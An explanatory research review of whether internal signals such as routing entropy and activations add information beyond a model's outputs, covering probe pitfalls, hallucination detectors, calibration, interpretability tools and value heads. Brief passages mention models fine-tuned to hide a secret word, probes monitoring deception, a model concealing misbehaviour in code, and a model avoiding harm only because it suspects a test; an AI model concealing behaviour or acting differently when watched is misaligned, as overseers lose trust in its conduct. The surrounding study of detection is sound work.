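A signal can depend on what a network has learned and still be redundant, because the model's confidence or the text may contain the same information. One test is to compare answers in which the model had the same confidence, such as 80%. If those with a high signal are right more often than those with a low signal, the signal adds information about correctness. If both groups are right equally often at every level of confidence, the signal adds nothing, however well it predicts correctness by itself.

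Incremental information is the size of this addition. Let T be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R the internal signal, and O the outputs or text. Then

I(T; R | O) = H(T | O) − H(T | O, R).

The first term is the average uncertainty about correctness for someone who knows O, and the second is the average uncertainty for someone who knows both O and R. The difference is zero exactly when P(T = 1 | O, R) always equals P(T = 1 | O). With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For example, if half the answers are right, a signal that splits them into two equal groups, one 45% right and the other 55% right, adds about 0.005 nats.

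The result depends on what O includes, and a richer O can leave more for the signal to add. Suppose O and R are two coin tosses, and T is 1 if they match. R alone gives no information about T, but R and O together determine it. A signal that adds nothing to a model's confidence may therefore add something to its full set of output scores.

If O is all the text the model has read and written, the model's activations add no information to O, because the text and the model's fixed weights determine them, apart from small numerical errors. A probe that beats a text classifier therefore shows that some information is easier to extract from the activations than from the text, even though the text also contains it.

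### A better probe without new information

Researchers usually estimate incremental information by training one probe on O and another on O and R, then comparing their losses on held-out data. For ideal probes, the difference would be I(T; R | O). For real ones,

loss(O) − loss(O, R) = I(T; R | O) + e(O) − e(O, R),

where each e is a probe's shortfall from the best possible predictions. A poor baseline probe can therefore create a gain when the signal adds nothing. A real contribution can also disappear if the extra inputs make the second probe harder to train.

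*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* proves the first point with a small example. O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, R is O², and the chance of a correct answer is σ(O²), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

| O | R | Chance of a correct answer | Best logistic probe on O |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 |

A logistic probe on O predicts σ(aO + b), which can only rise, fall or stay flat as O increases. The true probability is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a nonzero slope doesn't help. The probe does best by always predicting the average, 0.654, which gives a loss of 0.645 nats. A probe that also receives R can predict σ(R), the true probability, and its loss is 0.619 nats. Since R can be computed from O, the whole gain of 0.0257 nats comes from information that O already contained but the first probe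 could not use.

A baseline probe that could compute O² would remove this gain. More data would not, and neither would the common precaution of filling the baseline probe's spare inputs with zeros so that both probes have the same number of parameters. The redundancy doesn't have to be exact. Adding independent noise of up to ±0.5 to R still leaves a gain of 0.019 nats, even though the noisy R also adds no information.

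### An audit with a known answer

The same paper audits probes on vision transformers, networks that classify images, to find out how often this kind of inference goes wrong in practice. Some of these networks adapt their computation to each image through choices called routing, such as which part of the network processes the image or how to combine the outputs of earlier layers. Here R is the entropy of the routing at each layer, which is high when the network spreads its choice over many options.

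The experimenters built a test in which they knew that routing added nothing:

1. They recorded the outputs and routing of a trained model on 10,000 images and divided the images into two halves.
2. On the first half, they fitted a logistic function g that predicts correctness from the model's confidence, then froze it.
3. On the second half, they kept each image's real outputs and routing but replaced its correctness label with a weighted coin toss, which came up "correct" with probability g(confidence).
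4. They trained one probe on the outputs and another on the outputs and routing to predict the new labels, and compared them on held-out images.

Routing kept its real correlation with confidence, and confidence still predicted the labels, but routing could not add anything to that prediction. An ordinary label shuffle would also have broken the link between confidence and correctness, so it could not have tested whether routing adds anything beyond confidence.

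The experimenters counted a gain if routing clearly improved both log loss and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. They used 100 sets of labels for each of six models. With confidence as O, probes with one hidden layer showed a false gain in 308 of 600 evaluations, and linear probes showed none. The number of false gains per model ranged from 8 to 100. Across four versions of O, including the sorted probabilities of all the classes, the hidden-layer probes showed 528 false gains in 1,920 evaluations.

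Shuffled routing was an unreliable control. Real routing falsely beat routing shuffled among all the images in 308 of the 1,920 evaluations. Shuffling only among images with similar outputs reduced the false gains only slightly, to 293. Shuffling among all images breaks the link between routing and the outputs as well as the link between routing and correctness. Real routing partly duplicates confidence, so it can help a probe predict correctness when shuffled routing can't, even if it adds no information.

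### How the choice of checkpoint created false gains

The O² example can't explain the 308 false gains that appeared when O was confidence, because the labels followed a logistic function of confidence, which even the simplest baseline probe could represent. The experimenters traced the false gains to how their software chose which version of a probe to keep.

The experimenters trained the hidden-layer probes with scikit-learn's early-stopping option, which sets aside part of the training data and keeps the version of the probe with the highest accuracy on it. But they then compared the probes by log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.5, so it can stop improving long before the probabilities are good.

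To isolate the cause, they trained every probe for 100 passes through the data and picked two versions from the same training run, one by accuracy and one by log loss. The table shows how far each probe's loss exceeded that of g, the function that generated the labels.

| Version kept | Excess loss, outputs only | Excess loss, outputs and routing | Apparent gain from routing | False gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
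| Highest accuracy | 0.0264 nats | 0.0144 nats | +0.0119 nats | 50 of 120 |
| Lowest log loss | 0.0007 nats | 0.0080 nats | −0.0073 nats | 0 of 120 |

Selecting by accuracy hurt the baseline probe most. On average, it kept the baseline from pass 18, whereas selecting by log loss would have kept it from pass 56. For the probe with routing, the two passes were much closer, at 37 and 42. Most of the apparent gain from routing came from comparing a well-trained probe with a poorly trained baseline.

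The same thing happened with a probe the experimenters wrote in different software, where false gains fell from 83 of 120 to none. When they replaced routing with random numbers, false gains fell from 80 to none. In the full set of 1,920 evaluations, selecting by log loss removed all 528 false gains over the outputs. It also reduced false gains over shuffled routing from 308 to 27 for the ordinary shuffle and from 293 to 26 for the restricted one. The shuffled controls in this audit therefore failed mainly because of how the software selected the probes.

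### The conditional permutation test

Even with the selection rule fixed, the comparison rarely detected small signals. When the experimenters implanted a real signal of about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. At 0.01 nats, it detected the signal at most once in 20 trials. The extra inputs usually hurt the probe's performance more than the signal improved it.

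A conditional permutation test did better. It shuffles the routing but tries to preserve its relationship with the outputs:

1. On the first half of the images, fit a model q(R | O) of which routing is typical for which outputs. This step doesn't use the correctness labels.
2. On the second half, reassign the routing among the images. An arrangement π has a probability proportional to the product of q(R_π(i) | O_i) over all images i, so each image tends to receive routing that is plausible for its outputs.
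3. Retrain the probe on the reassigned routing and record its gain over the baseline.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 79 gains, and compute the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test.

The test is valid if q is correct. All 80 gains, including the real one, use the same baseline probe, so a badly trained baseline shifts them equally and leaves p unchanged.

Using probes with a hidden layer, selected by log loss, this test detected the implanted 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. It gave one false alarm in 40 trials without a signal. Using linear probes, which suit the signal's simple form, it detected the 0.005-nat signal in 191 of 200 trials in one setting and all 200 in the other, but it detected a 0.002-nat signal in only 86 and 129 of 200. A negative result therefore can't rule out a small contribution.

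A positive result depends on q, which researchers have to estimate. In the evaluations with artificial labels, the test gave false alarms in 59 of 3,840 cases (1.5%), so q worked well enough there. But in a small check that doubled the number of steps used to generate each arrangement, 9 of 16 p-values moved by more than the allowed 1/80.

On real correctness labels, the test showed evidence that routing adds information in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and version of O. All 12 were in five families based on one network design. Eight held up under two other versions of q. None passed a stricter check that also required real routing to beat random numbers, although a signal can add information without passing it. The estimated contributions were small, averaging 0.001–0.005 nats, whereas the original probe comparison had shown gains of up to 0.069 nats.

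### Beating shuffled signals but not confidence

A companion study shows how much the choice of baseline matters on real labels. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 24 image classifiers in which each layer uses a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. Evenly spread weights may look like a sign that the network is unsure.

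A probe that received confidence and the routing entropies had a log loss 0.0003 nats lower than the same probe with shuffled entropies, but 0.0013 nats higher than a probe with confidence alone. The 95% intervals for both differences excluded zero. With only the shuffled baseline, routing entropy would have seemed to help predict errors, even though adding it to confidence made the predictions worse.

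Liang and colleagues also tested routing without training a probe. They sorted images into 15 bins by confidence and, within each bin, compared accuracy on images with focused routing and images with spread-out routing. They built the null distribution by shuffling the routing scores within each bin. Two of the 30 models had p-values below 0.05 (0.038 and 0.049), about as many as chance would produce. When they retrained those two designs from different random starting points, the p-values were between 0.48 and 0.93.

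Despite these results, routing may still add something. When Liang and colleagues implanted a signal of 0.010 nats, their probe recovered only 24–59% of the possible gain, depending on the network and dataset. At 0.005 nats, it recovered 6–32% in three of the four settings and did worse than the baseline in the fourth. A comparison that used the full set of output scores instead of confidence was inconclusive. Both studies demonstrate a weakness of the method, but they cover image classifiers and so don't show how much internal signals add in language models.

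### What activations add in language models

Li and colleagues measured how much activations add to a baseline that combines text and output signals. To guard against a weak baseline, they checked that its AUROC was no more than 0.02 below that of any of its parts. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding activations raised the AUROC for detecting invented security codes by only 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.060, but it fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response, so about a third of the gain had depended on text missing from the first baseline.

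Question difficulty can have a similar effect. Kirin's probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning easily beat the model's confidence on logic puzzles. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the confidence baseline, which then did about as well as the probe. Adding the activations to this stronger baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

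The probe could also tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, so difficulty did not explain all of its performance. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. Much of what the probe detected was therefore present in the text, at least for a capable model.

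Sometimes the text a probe reads already contains the answer. An earlier version of Kirin's test let the probe read everything before the line marked as the final answer, and 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Probes that monitor for deception have the same problem if the text reveals the deception. Even the length of an answer can help predict hallucinations.

### Tools for an investigating agent

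Some newer tools describe activations in words, which a person or an AI agent can use to investigate a model's behaviour. The surface baseline for these tools is an agent that reads only the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a paper from a project at the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers began with behaviours that models show in real conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It usually said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating agent edited the prompt and sampled 30 responses to each version. With the original names, Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once, so the misleading names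 had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were not easy to spot, because the investigating agent had thought those edits promising enough to test.

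A second agent then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A **sparse autoencoder** lists the most active latents at a chosen token, with a short label for each.

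The agent could read activations but not change them, and it could not run the edited prompt because that would have revealed the answer. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with each of three models as the agent.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
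| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Across different numbers of tool calls or tokens, Opus's AUROC differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues had another AI model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but it didn't succeed. The transcript-only scores left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

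The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one error, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, Opus leaned towards the correct explanation, that Gemma had copied the default. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

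The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common and appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these hints predicted which claims were true slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. But the transcript-only predictions already had an AUROC of 0.77 on these claims, and adding the hints changed that by only 0.001.

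Karvonen and colleagues also tested four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The autoencoder therefore wasn't needed to think of these explanations, though it may still have been useful for confirming them.

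Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its safety reports for new models, for instance to support a claim that a model knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the case studies in these reports don't include a transcript-only comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool added. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

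### When access to activations helped

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that access to activations more than doubled an agent's success at working out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. They tested the agent on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts about a topic such as baking, some gave harmful advice, and others played a game in which they had to hide a secret word.

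Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and averaged the difference in their activations. They translated this average difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on baking, the results included words such as "culinary" and text about cakes.

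The agent, GPT-5, received these activation results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. It identified the details for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them. When it had the activation results but could not send any prompts, it identified the broad purpose for 82% and the details for 24%.

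The visible text contained much less of the answer in this study than in the one on prompt edits, where the cause was always somewhere in the transcript. A model that has learned false facts about baking may show no sign of it until someone asks about baking, so an agent that doesn't know the topic has to guess what to ask. The models with a secret word fit this explanation, because they openly revealed that they were playing a game, and agents without access to activations did very well on them.

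The agents also had to find different kinds of information. To identify a fine-tuning topic, an agent only needs to notice a concept that is out of place, such as cakes in the activations for an unrelated text. To predict the effect of an edit, it needs to know which of the many concepts in a prompt caused the behaviour, and it can't learn that from a list of active concepts. Minder and colleagues' agent also received a comparison with the original model and the results of changing the activations, while Karvonen and colleagues' tools could only read the activations of a single model.

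The narrow training also made the task unusually easy. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no detectable traces. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model with broader training.

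In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the online summary of the prompt-edit study, one of the researchers argues that internal tools are most likely to help when behavioural experiments are difficult. For example, a model might avoid causing harm only because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers could in principle check this by making the test more realistic, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could do serious harm. Without such a scenario, they would also lack an independent answer against which to check the internal tool.

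## Confidence scores and hallucination detectors

A hallucination is a fluent but false answer, and a hallucination detector scores a model's answers to separate the false ones from the true ones. Most detectors use a confidence score. The simplest scores need only the model's output probabilities, while others need extra answers or the model's activations.

### How the scores work

Suppose a model writes an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and p_t(v) is the probability it gives to token v at position t.

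- **Token probability.** The average log-probability, (1/n) Σ log p_t(y_t), is high when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of minus this average, so it ranks answers in the opposite order. Some researchers use the least probable token instead of the average, because a single wrong digit can spoil an answer.
- **Entropy.** H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v), summed over the vocabulary, measures how widely the model spread its probability at position t. Detectors use the mean or the highest value over the answer.
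- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of new answers that match the original. Semantic entropy instead groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share in group c. If seven of ten answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Nice, it is 0.80 nats. If all ten name Paris in different words, it is zero.
- **Stated confidence.** The researcher asks the model for a number from 0 to 100, or whether it would keep or withdraw its answer. The true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues used also belongs here. Its score, P(True), is usually the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".
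- **A probe for correctness.** A classifier trained on graded answers computes σ(w·h + b), where h is often the average activation vector over the answer's tokens.

Token probability and entropy partly measure uncertainty about wording. A model may split probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" while assigning almost none to other cities. Semantic entropy avoids this problem but requires sampling several answers, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. A probe might detect such an error, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

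### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 70% confidence to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, even though its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

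*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) recommends checking whether confidence varies with correctness before calculating calibration or any other measure. The check first removes non-answers and values produced by the software instead of the model. It then calculates L, the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and F, the share of right answers with low confidence. For a score with only two levels, AUROC = 1 − (L + F)/2. A signal is "valid" only if high confidence is reliably more common among right answers than wrong ones, and neither L nor F is extreme.

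Twenty models answered 452 two-choice questions and decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen passed the check, four had uncertain results, and DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its correct answers, failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors were too few for a firm verdict. The check needs at least 35 wrong answers to establish blanket confidence, even if a model keeps them all.

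Whether a model passes on numerical confidence depends on the cutoff for "high" confidence. Cacioli also tested 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of them. With a cutoff of 50, 24 models failed, but 28 or 29 passed with a cutoff of 90 or 95. The raw numbers still ranked answers moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.697. However, a model can pass even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of only 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

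The April 2026 version of this work mistakenly reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, because the software had recorded 71 refusals to answer as confident answers and the grader had marked them as incorrect. Cacioli corrected this in November.

### Answer length as a detector

Length is one of the simplest surface baselines for a hallucination detector. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested it on three sets of factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model gave one main answer and ten randomly sampled ones per question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the main answer. The table shows results for prompts that included five example answers. EigenScore and effective rank are calculated from activations.

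| Average AUROC over three question sets | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. On each model, the best length score beat both activation-based detectors, but the best score differed between the two models, so choosing it separately for each one overstates the baseline's performance. Semantic entropy had a higher average than every length score on both models. Across the six combinations of model and question set, a length score beat semantic entropy once and tied with it once. Variation in length is also a crude measure of disagreement among samples, so its success doesn't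 come only from wrong answers being longer.

EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. This made it look especially good in evaluations that graded answers by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. A long correct answer contains many words that a short reference lacks, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold for correctness. A detector could therefore predict the grade by tracking length, without detecting errors.

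When Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral on one question set fell from 0.873 to 0.669, and perplexity's fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They report the perplexity drop as 45.9% because they divide by the lower score; as a share of the original score, it is 31%. Semantic entropy's average AUROC for Llama hardly changed, from 0.751 with ROUGE to 0.760 with GPT-4o-mini. On 200 answers that people also graded, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human grades far better than ROUGE did. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong.

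Length is a weak baseline on some data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe given only the length of TruthfulQA answers reached an AUROC of 0.54.

### When the wording reveals the label

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections of answers in *PARALLAX*. In four collections, the prompts contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. To measure this, they built a text baseline from the similarity in wording between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. A detector used in practice would not have the reference answer, so this baseline shows how much the wording reveals, not how well a practical text classifier would do.

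The other two collections, RAGTruth and HaluBench, had no reference answer in the prompt. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| AUROC | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
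| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

SAPLMA and DRIFT are linear probes trained on labelled answers. SAPLMA uses one layer, and DRIFT uses the differences between four layers. MIND, HaloScope and INSIDE use activations without correctness labels. INSIDE introduced EigenScore.

DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval was mostly an artefact. It fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. SAPLMA and DRIFT did much better on HaluBench, where both averaged about 0.88 across 12 models. On TruthfulQA they averaged 0.71 and 0.67, about the same as the text baseline.

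Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that these two probes were the only consistent exceptions to near-chance performance. An AUROC of 0.67 on HaluBench is low, but chance would rarely produce it on 500 answers. Two other methods that learn from labels, HaMI and PRISM, scored 0.87 and 0.80 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their full results include a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary among samples. They also report the text baseline's HaluBench score as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another.

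These discrepancies make small differences between methods unreliable. The large lead on HaluBench of SAPLMA and DRIFT over methods that don't use labels is more convincing. So is their failure on RAGTruth, where a detector has to judge whether an answer is faithful to supplied documents. Because the two probes learned from labels, their lead doesn't show that activations contain more information than the outputs.

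A probe can also detect one kind of error very well and miss another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* planted a wrong intermediate result in a chain of arithmetic. Probes detected it with an AUROC above 0.98 but were near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it was almost always at one of the two extremes and error rates were similar at both.

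### Self-knowledge and outside observers

If a model has special knowledge of its own abilities, its confidence should predict its success better than an outside observer can. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then tested whether they could.

They asked one or two typical models per benchmark 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as each model's confidence. They compared this with the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from surface features of the text, such as its length and how often "maybe" or "wait" appeared.

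| AUROC | Model's own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
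| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The classifier in the last column clearly beat the model's own confidence on the first three benchmarks, and on SQuAD it did better for one model and worse for the other. It depended partly on the model, because its input included the reasoning that the model wrote while judging its confidence. It was also trained on correctness labels, whereas the model's "yes" answers involved no such training. The average of all models is a fairer comparison, and it beat the model's own confidence in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two were almost equal.

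Moran and Whiting also compared models in pairs. When one model was more confident than another about a question, it was hardly more likely to answer it better. On SQuAD the correlation was 0.037, and it disappeared among models with similar accuracy. MATH seemed to be an exception, but reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could, so their confidence reflected an attempt at the answer.

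The models' stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a shared estimate of which questions are hard, and little about each model's own strengths. Their activations may contain slightly more information about those strengths, as Ashuach and colleagues found on some factual questions.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined whether models can report on their own activations, which is a different kind of self-knowledge. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on Llama's activations to recognise descriptions of immoral acts and used its scores to sort sentences into two classes. They showed Llama some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Llama's success seemed to show that it had knowledge of its own activations, but it could also have labelled the sentences by recognising immoral acts.

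Singh and colleagues separated these explanations by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still used Llama's activations to score each sentence, but the scores no longer matched the sentence's moral content. Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

In a second version of the task, the classes came from the main direction of variation in the activations. A linear classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, typically did as well as Llama or better, so the task did not require access to later activations. Neither result proves that Llama lacks access to its later activations, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

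Tests in which a model has to detect that researchers have altered its activations have a similar problem. Llama 3.1 70B often detected the change, but it also reported altered activations when researchers merely prompted it to be obsessed with some concept. When the options were altered text, altered activations and no change, it performed near chance. It may have noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell whether the change was in the text or in its activations.

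### Confident answers that are wrong

A probe can help most when an answer is wrong even though every output score looks good. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company filings. Three models answered about 6,100 questions each. For every wrong answer and a random subset of the correct ones, Wang sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

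Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. Wang trained a linear probe on activations averaged over the answer, taken two-thirds of the way through the network. Wang kept all questions about the same document together in either the training set or the test set. The output baselines were P(True), three token-probability scores, and a classifier trained on all four with the same labels as the probe.

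| AUROC among confident answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Combined output scores | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| Probe's lead over the best single score, 95% interval | 0.125–0.178 | 0.098–0.201 | 0.101–0.160 |

Sampling agreement is the same for all these answers, so the probe must be adding information beyond it. The probe also beat the combined scores for all three models, by 0.109–0.161. When Wang removed refusals to answer, this lead changed by only about 0.01, so refusals didn't explain it.

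Wang ranked Qwen's confident answers by the probe's score. Of the most suspicious 5%, 79% were wrong, which is 3.4 times the base rate. That 5% contained 17% of the confident errors. Checking the most suspicious 30% would find 60% of the confident errors, and 45% of the checked answers would be wrong.

If reviewers checked 20% of all Qwen's answers, they would find 45% of the errors using the probe, 38% using the combined output scores and 20% by choosing answers at random. For Llama, they would find 38% using either the probe or the combined scores. The probe does not need eight samples per question, as measuring agreement does. Over all answers, agreement among eight samples was a better detector than the probe for Llama (AUROC 0.820 against 0.764) but much worse for Qwen (0.651 against 0.786), which repeated its errors far more often.

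The probe's advantage was largest for calculation errors. On confident answers where the model had found the right figures but calculated the wrong result, the probe's AUROC was 0.70–0.74, against 0.50–0.56 for the combined scores. The probe's advantage was also large for answers with the wrong sign, but it had no consistent advantage for errors of scale, such as a misplaced decimal point.

With shuffled labels, the probe scored about 0.5, but the same probe on an untrained copy of Qwen reached 0.625. Wang therefore uses 0.63 as the reference point instead of 0.5. The comparison is rough, because the untrained network was tested on a pilot set of 800 questions that was not limited to confident answers. Still, it suggests Llama's 0.701 is modest.

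Wang did not test a classifier that read the question or the answer, so the study shows that the probe beats output scores but not that it beats a classifier using the text. Most of the probe's advantage over output scores was present before the model began its answer, which suggests that the probe partly detects which questions are hard. A score from that stage can help reviewers decide which questions to check, but it can't help choose among several answers to the same question.

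The evidence was weaker on TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions. The probe beat the best output score by 0.06–0.12, but each model made only 44–74 confident errors, and two of the three intervals included zero. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other lost 0.07–0.16 in AUROC and usually did worse than the output scores.

*The Confidence Manifold* also found a gap between probes and output scores only on TruthfulQA's misconceptions. There, P(True) for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.48, while a classifier that compared activations with the averages for correct and incorrect answers reached 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93–0.95 and the classifier 0.91–0.97.

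Those experiments used answers supplied by the benchmarks, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text baseline suggests that some of the TruthfulQA labels can be guessed from the wording of the answers. Wang's models wrote their own answers, so the financial results are better evidence that activations can be used to detect confident errors.

The probes transferred poorly here too. Those trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39–0.66 on the three ordinary sets. Training on several datasets at once raised the averages to 0.73–0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions, but hardly helped the three older GPT-2 models.

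## Value heads and critics

Value heads, and the critics that serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning, can be accurate because they recognise easy questions or because they recognise good answers to a given question. Only the second ability helps to choose among several answers, but an ordinary AUROC mostly measures the first.

### What a value head learns

Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a model a reward r of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of an unfinished answer is

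V(s_t) = E[r | s_t],

where s_t is the question plus everything the model has written so far. This is the probability that the model will end up with a correct answer if it continues from there. The critic is the part of the training system that estimates this value, and the training algorithm uses the estimate to judge whether an answer turned out better or worse than expected.

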